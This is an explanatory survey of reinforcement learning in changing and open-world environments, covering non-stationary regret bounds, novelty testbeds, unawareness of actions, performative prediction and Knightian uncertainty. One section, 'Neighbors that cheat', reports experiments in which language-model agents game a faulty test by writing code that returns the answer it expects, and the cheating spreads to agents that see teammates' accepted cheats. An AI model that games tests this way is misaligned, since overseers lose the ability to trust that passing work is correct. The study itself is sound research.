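Choosing W = (K/(V + 1))^(2/3) makes the two costs about equal and gives a bound of order K^(2/3) (V + 1)^(1/3). For 1,000 episodes, the formulas give these values:

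| Budget V | Window W | Regret bound | Bound per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 25 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 124 | 4 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the reward for an episode is at most 1, the bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because an agent that earned no reward would also satisfy it. The bound in the first row is looser than necessary because the formula uses V + 1 to cover all budgets. If nothing changes, the agent can keep all its records, and the first term of the bound falls to √1,000, or about 32.

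The guarantee is much weaker once the size of the problem is included. With S states and A actions, the bound is larger by a factor of H^(5/3) S^(2/3) A^(1/3), which is more than 2,000 for 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions. Even on a website that never changes, the guarantee would be uninformative until the agent had completed about ten million episodes. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how losses grow with change than for predicting how a real web agent will perform.

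It also assumes that the set of states is finite, the list of actions never changes, and the agent's skill library gives every action some chance of being chosen. Choosing the best window requires knowing V before the run starts. The benchmark is the best policy for each episode among policies that are penalized for departing from the library's recommendations, so the agent could match it and still earn less reward than an unrestricted policy.

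### Averaging over changing rules

SWOP builds on *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, in which Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) found that a sliding window can mislead an agent in an MDP in a way that does not happen in a bandit problem. Their example amounts to two rooms connected by two doors, with exactly one door unlocked at any time. The agent can always cross in one step if it picks the unlocked door. But if it keeps trying one door for a long time, and the lock switches doors at unlucky moments, it may cross only twice in a window of W steps. The agent would then infer from its records that both doors are almost always locked and that crossing takes about W steps, although this was never true.

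To avoid this, Cheung and colleagues allow the planner to consider transition probabilities further from the recorded averages than noise alone would justify. The planner then chooses the most favorable model in this wider range, so the agent keeps trying to cross. If B is the combined budget for changes in rewards and transitions, the method's dynamic regret over T steps is at most of order

D (B + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4).

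Here D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps on the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. The agent runs continuously rather than in episodes, so the bound holds only if the agent can always get from any state to any other. The states and actions are again finite, and the changes do not depend on what the agent does. That last condition excludes the hardest version of Forager, where the agent's eating causes species to die out.

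In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020), Mao and colleagues obtained a better rate for episodic MDPs with RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning that periodically discards everything it has learned. Its regret is at most of order S^(1/3) A^(1/3) V^(1/3) H T^(2/3), where T counts individual steps. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of about H^(1/3) in the worst case. However, a method designed for the worst case may waste useful experience in ordinary cases. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a significant gap between RestartQ-UCB's theoretical guarantee and its performance in experiments.

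### When nobody knows the budget

The designer of a web agent is unlikely to know how much websites will change next year. Cheung and colleagues therefore also proposed a method that divides the run into blocks, tries different window lengths, and treats the choice of length as a bandit problem. It achieves the same T^(3/4) rate without knowing the budgets.

A method called MASTER, introduced in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021), seemed to do better. It was designed to run copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and to restart when the rewards no longer fit a stationary environment. Its published regret bounds matched the best possible rates for several kinds of problem, without advance information about the changes.

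Later work has undermined these bounds. In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger in runs of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, and showed that its regret bound guarantees nothing for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. The same three researchers then found an error in the proof, which they report in *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026). The proof conditions on an event but calculates certain probabilities as if that event did not affect them, and the researchers know of no way to repair it.

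Their own method, DARLING, tests for changes directly. In occasional episodes the agent acts at random, and the method restarts learning if the average rewards or transition frequencies have shifted. For N abrupt changes over T episodes, its regret is of order √(SAH³NT), which matches a lower bound they also prove. The method works without knowledge of N, but the guarantee requires that changes be far enough apart to detect and that random actions have a minimum chance of reaching every state. In tests of 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average, DARLING earned more reward than the competing methods, even though almost all of the tests violated these conditions.

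This bound counts changes regardless of their size. Under gradual drift, the rules change in every episode, so N is about as large as T and the bound guarantees nothing useful. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method for bandits under drift. They compared it with WeightUCB, which gradually discounts old data and was given the true amount of variation. Their method did better when drift was slow, but WeightUCB overtook it in two of three types of problem as drift became faster. They suggest that slow drift looks like a fixed environment over short periods, while fast drift can spoil an agent's estimates before it has enough evidence to restart.

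Not knowing the budget also unavoidably worsens performance in some problems. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, considers bandits whose rewards have no noise, so trying an arm once reveals its current value. The agent still has to check whether neglected arms have improved, and each check loses reward if they have not. Zhang proves that no single policy can match the best rate for every budget, and that any policy must fall short by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) in some cases. With A = 10 arms and T = 100,000 steps, that factor is 10, ignoring constants.

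### The cost of updating a plan

All these bounds measure lost reward and ignore computing time, but even an agent that knew exactly what had changed would need time to compute the consequences. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study an agent that has already solved an MDP when two transition probabilities change for one action in one state. They ask how long it takes to update an estimate of the best achievable reward from the starting state.

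In the worst case, each update takes nearly as long as reading the whole problem again. Over a sequence of such changes, the average time per update is (SAH)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as the problem grows. This holds even if the agent only needs to tell whether the best total reward is at least H/4 in some round or at most H/100 in every round.

The proof starts from the problem of finding out, given two collections of n sets, whether a set in one collection contains a set in the other. Papadimitriou and Peng build an MDP whose states represent the first collection. They then load the second collection into it one set at a time by making small changes to the transitions. After each set is loaded, the value of the best policy shows whether there is a match. The search takes about n² units of time and the sequence has only about n changes, so each update must take about n units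 on average.

This argument depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It is about deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments if each condition can involve enough variables.

The result suggests that restarting may be no less efficient than repairing an old solution, though it does not rule out fast updates in MDPs with helpful structure. Papadimitriou and Peng also found that adding a new action to a state is much easier to handle than changing an existing one. When an action is added, the time needed to update an approximate solution depends on H and the required accuracy but not on the number of states.

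### The amount and the kind of change

A variation budget measures how much the environment changes, but not how predictable the changes are. If the reward for sending an elevator to the ground floor goes from 0 to 1 every morning and back every evening, the budget grows by 2 a day, or 730 a year, even though a controller with a clock can predict every change. The budget also counts only the largest change at each step, so a new layout on one obscure page can add as much to it as a redesign of the whole website.

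The budget doesn't measure the addition of a new action, because the sums that define it compare the same states and actions before and after a change. In SWOP, a skill that stops working remains on the list of actions, so the budget can count its failure as a lower reward or a different transition.

Within these limits, the theory shows that how fast an environment's rules change matters to designers, though none of the textbook's seven dimensions captures it. A shopping site that changes its checkout process once a decade has the same seven labels as one that changes it every night. An agent can average over years of purchases on the first site, but yesterday's records may be misleading on the second.

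## What happens when new kinds of objects, actions and agents appear?

Besides changing its checkout process, a shopping site can add a chat assistant, let customers pay in installments, or open its pages to other companies' software agents. A variation budget cannot measure these additions. An MDP cannot represent them either, because it defines probabilities and rewards only for fixed sets of states and actions.

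The seven dimensions rely on similar lists. To call an environment fully observable, the designer must know what a complete state contains. A video game is unknown to someone who has not learned what its buttons do, but the known/unknown distinction does not cover a player who never finds out that a button exists. An environment is multiagent if other agents are present, whether or not the same agents remain over time.

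A defender of the textbook could point out that, as with hidden modes, a fixed model is still available if its lists of objects and actions are long enough. A web agent's basic actions are clicks and keystrokes, so it can already operate a button that a site will add next year, and a designer can reserve spare entries for objects that do not exist yet. The agent still has to find out what the new object does, or which of an enormous number of keystroke sequences has become useful.

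### New objects and rules

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) defines *open-world learning* in terms of an agent whose expertise works acceptably in some range of environments until sudden, unannounced changes make the agent perform worse. From limited experience of the new conditions, the agent has to work out when the environment changed and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters an unfamiliar region, where strange kelp may foul its propellers, predators may attack it, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent may degrade its batteries.

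Langley argues that this takes four abilities:

- *Performance*: pursuing goals with the expertise the agent already has.
- *Monitoring*: comparing observations with expectations, and so noticing that the vehicle keeps veering to the right.
- *Diagnosis*: proposing explanations, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and choosing among them.
- *Repair*: correcting the part of the expertise that caused the problem, for example by adopting a new model of the propeller.

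Langley assumes that each change lasts long enough to be worth learning about and leaves much of the environment as it was, so relearning everything would waste time. Choi and colleagues needed a similar assumption about regularity for their hidden modes. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) argues that open-world learning can be constrained. An agent that has to learn from a few examples needs some bias about what it might be learning. For agents with bodies, Langley suggests that all new knowledge should take the form of concepts, maps, skills or natural processes.

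DARPA's *SAIL-ON* program funded much of the research on such changes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was concerned that AI systems could master chess and Go but adapted poorly to changing weather, unfamiliar terrain or an adversary's surprise actions. The program distinguished nine kinds of novelty, which Langley matches to four broader families of change:

| Family of change | Examples | SAIL-ON's kinds of novelty |
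|---|---|---|
| Space and time | Ocean currents reverse | Environment |
| Structures | A new species appears; objects acquire a texture | Object classes, object attributes, representations |
| Processes | Hailstorms begin; the agent becomes able to jump | Interactions, capabilities |
| Constraints | Different things become digestible; the rules of a race change | Relations, goals, context |

Most of these changes would leave an environment's seven labels exactly as they were.

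### Secret changes to Monopoly

Langley recommends separate measures of how long an agent takes to detect a change and how quickly it improves afterward, so that researchers can tell which ability failed. SAIL-ON's tests with the board game Monopoly followed this approach. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), each agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. The evaluators compared each agent's share of wins before and after the change. They kept most of the novelties secret from the teams that built the agents.

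*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one agent did when an independent evaluator tested it. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three opponents with preprogrammed strategies. The evaluator introduced a novelty in one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. Without any novelty, the agent won 76% of its games, where four equal players would win 25% each. The table gives percentages for easy, medium and hard novelties, in that order:

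| Kind of novelty | Novelties detected | Games won | Games won by best competing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 40 / 47 / 48 | 71 / 65 / 29 | 58 / 62 / 43 |
| Object attributes | 90 / 90 / 75 | 70 / 94 / 62 | 62 / 69 / 46 |
| Representations | 52 / 32 / 32 | 75 / 78 / 82 | 58 / 51 / 68 |

How often the agent detected changes had little to do with how well it coped with them. It noticed 32% of the hard changes of representation but won 82% of its games, more than under the ordinary rules. It noticed more of the hard changes to object classes, 48%, but won 29% of its games, well below the best competitor.

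Agents sometimes miss a novelty because it doesn't affect how they should play. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a system that detected 73.8% of the novelties in versions of Monopoly that another research team had secretly modified, with no false alarms. When it missed a novelty, its win rate did not always fall, so the best strategy may have stayed the same. Agents can also miss a novelty by chance. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports on a later evaluation with more than 20 novelties of each type, in which the dice sometimes kept the agent from ever taking a particular action, so it could not notice a new rule about that action.

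Whether a change counts as a novelty also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines an aspect of the world as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. A flipped room layout is novel to a robot that has memorized the original layout, but may not be novel to one that steers by measuring distances to nearby objects. A lamp's height may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner without affecting its work.

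The NovelGym testbed is a grid world in which an agent gathers wood, diamonds and platinum to build a pogo stick. The agent can trade with other characters, and a rival competes for the same resources. The designer can change the layout, the recipes, and the costs and effects of actions. The designer can also change the sets of objects and actions, which an ordinary MDP treats as fixed.

### When the key stops working

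A simpler testbed, which Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *NovGrid*, shows more clearly how agents recover. The agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and at some point the rules change without warning. Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by their effect on the best solution:

- A *barrier* makes the best solution longer. For example, a door that needed one key now needs two.
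- A *shortcut* makes it shorter. Lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on.
- A *delta* leaves the length the same. The blue key now opens the door instead of the yellow one.

NovGrid keeps the number of actions and the size of the agent's observations constant, so it tests changed rules more than additions to the lists. It includes four measures of how well an agent responds to a change. *Resilience* is how much better the old policy does than random behavior in the changed world, before any relearning. *One-shot adaptive performance* is the agent's performance after one episode in that world. *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps the agent needs to settle on a new policy, and *asymptotic adaptive performance* is how well that policy does compared with random behavior.

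Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, one of the algorithms in the Forager experiments, on a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 steps they switched which key worked. The agent's resilience was only 0.05, so its old policy had become almost worthless. Its performance after one episode was 0.22. A person would probably just try the other key, but the agent needed about 300,000 more steps to settle on a new policy, which earned a reward of 0.8, less than before the switch.

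An agent can discover a new solution only if it tries something different. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, therefore compared eleven methods of exploration, including ordinary PPO, on five novelties. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the weights of the agent's neural network, and RE3, which encourages the agent to visit a wide range of states, adapted well most consistently. ICM rewards curiosity about changes that the agent itself causes. Balloch suggests that this may lead it to ignore a novelty that it did not cause. The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, that four of the methods needed to adapt:

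| Method | A different key opens the door | Safe lava becomes deadly |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 |

These averages include only runs that learned both the old task and the new one, and individual runs varied widely.

When lava became safe, by contrast, the old route still worked, so the agent's reward did not fall and nothing prompted it to explore. Some methods never found the shortcut, and NoisyNets, which had done well with the keys, also struggled. An agent that looks for change only when its performance drops will miss new opportunities.

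Balloch also tested two agents that learn a model of the world and practice in it. Dreamer uses a neural network as its model, while WorldCloner learns explicit rules, such as which key opens the door, and uses them to detect novelties and simulate the changed world. Dreamer recovered first when the key changed but never learned that the lava had become safe. WorldCloner found the shortcut across the lava faster than PPO. All of these agents had learned a single small task from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about a language model, which starts with a great deal of information about keys and doors.

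### Actions the agent has yet to discover

When a door needs a different key, the agent can try the keys it sees, but it can't try an action it has never thought of. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows its list of actions may be incomplete. New states are easier to handle, because an agent that knows all its actions can reach unfamiliar states by trying those actions, and standard algorithms allow for this.

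Their model adds an *explore* action to an ordinary MDP. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal another action, which the agent can use from then on. The probability of success is D(j, t), where j is the number of undiscovered actions in the current state and t − 1 is the number of times the agent has already explored there in vain. This probability can change in different ways as the search continues:

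- It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because the phone has only so much surface.
- It stays constant for an agent that tests possibilities at random.
- It falls for a mathematician who becomes more doubtful, with each failed attempt, that a proof exists.

Halpern and colleagues give an exact condition for success. Suppose that some undiscovered action would improve the agent's reward and that D(1, t) is always less than 1. The agent can then learn to act near-optimally if and only if

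D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞.

"Near-optimally" means that the agent's average reward eventually comes as close as required to the best average possible with the complete list of actions, with any required degree of confidence. If the MDP has only one state, the proof that learning is impossible uses D(j, t) in place of D(1, t).

To see why the sum matters, consider a state with one undiscovered action. The probability that the agent still hasn't found it after t attempts is

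(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t)).

This product is at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of the first t terms, so it shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the product never falls below some positive number. Three examples show the difference:

| D(1, t) | Sum | Still undiscovered after 9 attempts | After 99 | After 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
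| 0.05 | Infinite | 63% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Finite | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last row, the agent has less than a 50% chance of ever finding the action, even if it only explores. This is true even when the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring. Halpern and colleagues compare this to knowing how valuable a proof that P ≠ NP would be without knowing the proof.

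When the sum of the discovery probabilities is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to act near-optimally. It stops exploring a state when the running sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 100 states and a 5% probability of failure, this threshold is about 9. An agent with a constant discovery probability of 0.05 reaches it after 180 attempts per state, but one with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) needs about 12,200. If the sum grows even more slowly, such as log log t, learning takes exponential time.

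A designer can use this result to decide what to leave to the agent. A helicopter's controls can be divided into a finite number of settings, so a program that tries them at random has a constant chance of finding a useful one and can learn in a reasonable time. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 joints or other independent ways to move, so the number of possible sequences of movements is huge. If the agent's chance of discovering useful actions is too low, engineers have to design them. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the framework to such problems.

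The theorem has two important limitations in an open world. First, the designer must supply D, a probability of finding something that nobody has yet described, and it is disputed whether anyone can justify such a number. Second, the full set of actions is fixed. The agent gradually becomes aware of the actions in it, whereas a shopping site can create an action that was not possible yesterday.

### Agents that come and go

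The textbook labels a road as multiagent whether it has two cars or two hundred, and the label stays the same if all the drivers are replaced overnight. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of research on how agents model one another, found that almost all of this research assumes a *closed* system, where the agents all start at the same time and their number never changes. In an *open* system, agents can enter or leave at any time, perhaps without telling the others.

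Adam Eck, Leen-Kiat Soh, Prashant Doshi and others study open agent systems, including ones in which agents change type. For example, a firefighting robot that loses its pump may still be useful as a scout, but the robot next to it has to notice the change and stop relying on it for water.

The simplest way to plan for agents leaving is to add a variable for each neighbor that records whether it is present. But each variable doubles the number of states, so ten neighbors multiply it by 1,024. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes a method whose problem size grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The planner still has to consider whether each neighbor is present now and whether it will be present later.

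That method lets agents leave and return but doesn't let new ones enter. The designer can therefore list every agent in advance, and the planner only has to track which ones are present, so openness becomes another form of hidden state. A new agent is harder to handle because the planner has no variable for it and no model of how it behaves.

### Predictions that change their subject

Even when the same agents stay, a new system can change what they do. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quick, more drivers take it and the road becomes slower. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect *performative prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, a designer chooses a model's parameters θ to minimize its average error on data from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, so the quantity to minimize is the *performative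 risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is an example the model receives once it is in use, ℓ is the model's error on that example, and E is the average. The parameter θ appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the data used to evaluate them.

Suppose the app predicts a travel time of θ minutes, and drivers respond so that the actual average is 50 − 0.5θ. A prediction of 20 minutes attracts enough traffic to make the trip take 40. If the company retrains the app on the new data, it predicts 40, so fewer people drive that route and the trip takes 30. Further rounds give times of 35, 32.5 and so on, approaching 33.3, where the predicted and actual times match. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point *performatively stable* because it is the best model for the data it produces, although another model may have a lower performative risk.

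Retraining does not always converge. If the actual time is 75 − 1.25θ, the stable prediction is again 33.3, but a company that starts by predicting 32 gets 35, then 31.25, then 35.9, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is sufficiently well behaved. The hidden-mode MDP cannot represent problems of this kind, because its modes change regardless of what the agent does.

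### Neighbors that cheat

Other agents also influence a newly deployed system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session with a language model. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognizes the faulty test and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit correct code, which would fail the test, or stop and report the faulty test.

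In the first experiment, 7% of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents using the same model in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record held no accepted cheat and in 86% when it held one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

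The team instructions also contributed to the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

A teammate's cheat may lead an agent to think cheating is allowed, or it may show the agent how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record labeled it as accepted, which suggests that approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

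Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

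The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so in the textbook's terms each agent's program was unchanged and only its percepts differed. A designer who measured lone agents' average performance over a class of tasks would have concluded that cheating was rare. The experiments do not show how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use, because Vaid planted it in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But the same agent can behave very differently depending on what its neighbors do, an important fact that the label "multiagent" leaves out.

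### Novelty that never ends

NovGrid changes a rule once and gives the agent time to recover, whereas an open-ended environment keeps producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness formally. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or an agent's successive policies, and an observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t.

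The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always encounter something harder to predict.
- *Learnability*: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A simple case that meets both is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. If the system produces one aircraft design a year, an engineer who has studied the first 50 has an error of 10 on the design from year 60 and 50 on the design from year 100. Once the engineer has studied the first 90, the error on the design from year 100 falls to 10, but later designs remain harder to predict.

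Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability, so they don't count either of two kinds of television as open-ended. A television that shows random static is learnable, but nothing about it is new once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the observer keeps seeing something new but can't use past channels to predict the next one.

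A one-off novelty in NovGrid fails the first condition, since an agent that has learned which key works has nothing more to discover. In the hardest version of Forager, new species of mushroom keep replacing old ones, but that alone would not make the environment open-ended. If the color and reward of each new species were unrelated to those of earlier ones, the sequence would be like the television with unrelated channels.

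Like novelty and non-stationarity, open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, and a being that already knew all about aerospace engineering would find nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues use the term *finitely* open-ended for systems such as AdA, an agent that trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion possible variations in a simulated three-dimensional world. For a human observer, AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because of the limits of the task space and of the agent's network.

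In an environment that keeps producing new things, how quickly an agent recovers from one change is an incomplete measure of its performance. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, argue that a fully developed open-world learner should be *antifragile*, meaning it gets better at handling disruptions the more of them it experiences. Their example is the immune system. To test for this, researchers would have to expose an agent to a long series of related changes and check whether it recovers faster from the later ones.

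## Can probabilities be given to events nobody has thought of?

Russell and Norvig's terms don't cover the probability that Halpern and colleagues' theorem requires, because stochastic and nondeterministic models both start from a list of possible outcomes. Stochastic models assign probabilities to those outcomes, and nondeterministic models don't. A planner without probabilities can prepare for the worst outcome on the list, but this fails if the list is incomplete. For example, someone who has planned a picnic only for sun or rain is not prepared for a swarm of wasps, even with an accurate weather forecast.

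### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. An insurer with 10,000 similar houses, each with a 1-in-500 chance of fire in a given year, can expect about 20 fires and set its premiums accordingly. A company launching the first product of its kind has no group of similar cases from which to estimate its chance of success.

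Knight was less opposed to using probabilities than his reputation suggests. He thought the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to what people do in an isolated case, because they express their opinion as a figure such as "three chances in four" and treat it like any other probability. He listed events that nobody expected at all as a separate factor and hardly counted them as errors of judgment. The modern term *Knightian uncertainty* refers to uncertainty that cannot be given well-founded probabilities, and it often covers both events whose probability is unknown and events nobody has thought of.

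The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, dealt with the list itself. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth:

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
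| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage splits each state in two, which gives four states. He believed that this works in general, so that in principle a person could list every possible state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of their life. But he called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead have to reason about *small worlds*, which are simplified problems taken from the *grand world*, and he could not give general rules for choosing them.

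Savage also showed how a small world can mislead someone whose choices within it are perfectly consistent. In another of his examples, a man called Jones may think of a convertible as a definite prize, but its value to him depends on whether he gets to take a long vacation somewhere warm. Let B be an event, P(B) its probability in the grand world, and h and g the values of a better and a worse prize. If Jones treats the prizes as fixed, his choices will imply a different probability:

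Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Here E(h − g) is the average advantage of the better prize, and E(h − g | B) is its average advantage if B happens. Suppose the vacation has a probability of 0.5, and a convertible is worth 3 units more than nothing if Jones goes and 1 unit more if he doesn't. The average advantage is 2, so Q(B) = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. When the prize is a convertible, Jones will bet as if the vacation were 75% likely, and the error can't be detected from within the small world.

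In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, ignore Savage's restriction and treat his theory as the rational way to make every decision.

### Training for a closed world

An MDP is a small world in Savage's sense. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning researchers take such models too literally. They want agents that succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen. The usual theory assumes that an agent will be deployed in the environment it trained in. Extensions relax this assumption, but most require a researcher to specify in numbers how the environment might vary. In *meta-learning*, for example, an agent practices on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. If the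 new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, the best agent only has to recognize which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already has.

Lehman and colleagues go further and argue that optimizing hard within a closed world can make an agent more brittle outside it. An airplane that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly. If airports never close in the simulator, spare fuel only adds cost, and a better optimizer will more reliably remove it. The argument rests on examples like this one and the 2007 mortgage crisis, in which lenders assumed that large numbers of risky borrowers would not default together. The paper contains no experiment measuring how often this effect outweighs the ordinary benefits of more training.

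Generalizing from past examples may not help either. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A neural network will probably classify it as edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new.

Lehman and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as blind to time. One reason is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of an immediate one. Dividing experience into separate episodes has a similar effect. For example, a robot may strain its motors to finish each task slightly faster, but the damage appears only over its working life. Algorithms such as DQN also train on a mixture of old and recent experience without regard to when it occurred, so an agent cannot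 learn from the order in which it made and corrected its mistakes. These criticisms apply more to the most popular algorithms than to the whole field. SWOP's sliding window, for example, depends on the age of each record. Some algorithms also maximize average reward without discounting, but their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Lehman and colleagues also criticize the field for treating risk too narrowly. If two taxis both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by 5 minutes and the other by 20, a standard agent is indifferent between them. Methods that penalize variation or plan for the worst case do better, but they cover only the environments the designer included. Training usually evaluates one agent at a time, whereas a company may deploy many copies of the same policy. Lehman and colleagues warn that hundreds of self-driving cars could encounter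 the same rare weather and all fail on the same day.

They call the usual approach *anticipate-and-train*. Researchers collect problems, add variations they think might arise, train one policy on all of them and deploy it. The alternative is *diversify-and-filter*, in which a process keeps producing different solutions and later events eliminate the ones that fail. Their main example is biological evolution, which cannot assign probabilities to the future but has produced organisms that cope with large changes. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved there.

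Zebra mussels are a favorable example, because species that arrive in a new lake and die out attract little attention. Evolution is robust as a whole partly because it continues when individual species die out. Trilobites, for example, flourished for more than 200 million years and then became extinct. A taxi company cannot let most of its policies fail on public streets, so it would have to filter them in simulation. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions and eliminating those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. A person or model still has to come up with the test cases, but keeping a variety of solutions could help with a surprise that none of the tests included, since the solutions might not all fail in the same way.

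### Four Bayesian replies

The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a representative skeptic, rejected Knight's distinction and held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. This position is strong because an agent has to act whether or not it can justify a probability. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, a car that crosses an intersection acts as if the chance of a crash were below 1 in 10,000. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates acts as if they assigned probabilities to events and maximized expected value.

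However, a probability inferred from behavior may be a poor guide to what will happen. Friedman's claim also covers only events that someone can think of. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object that nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel without already having invented it.

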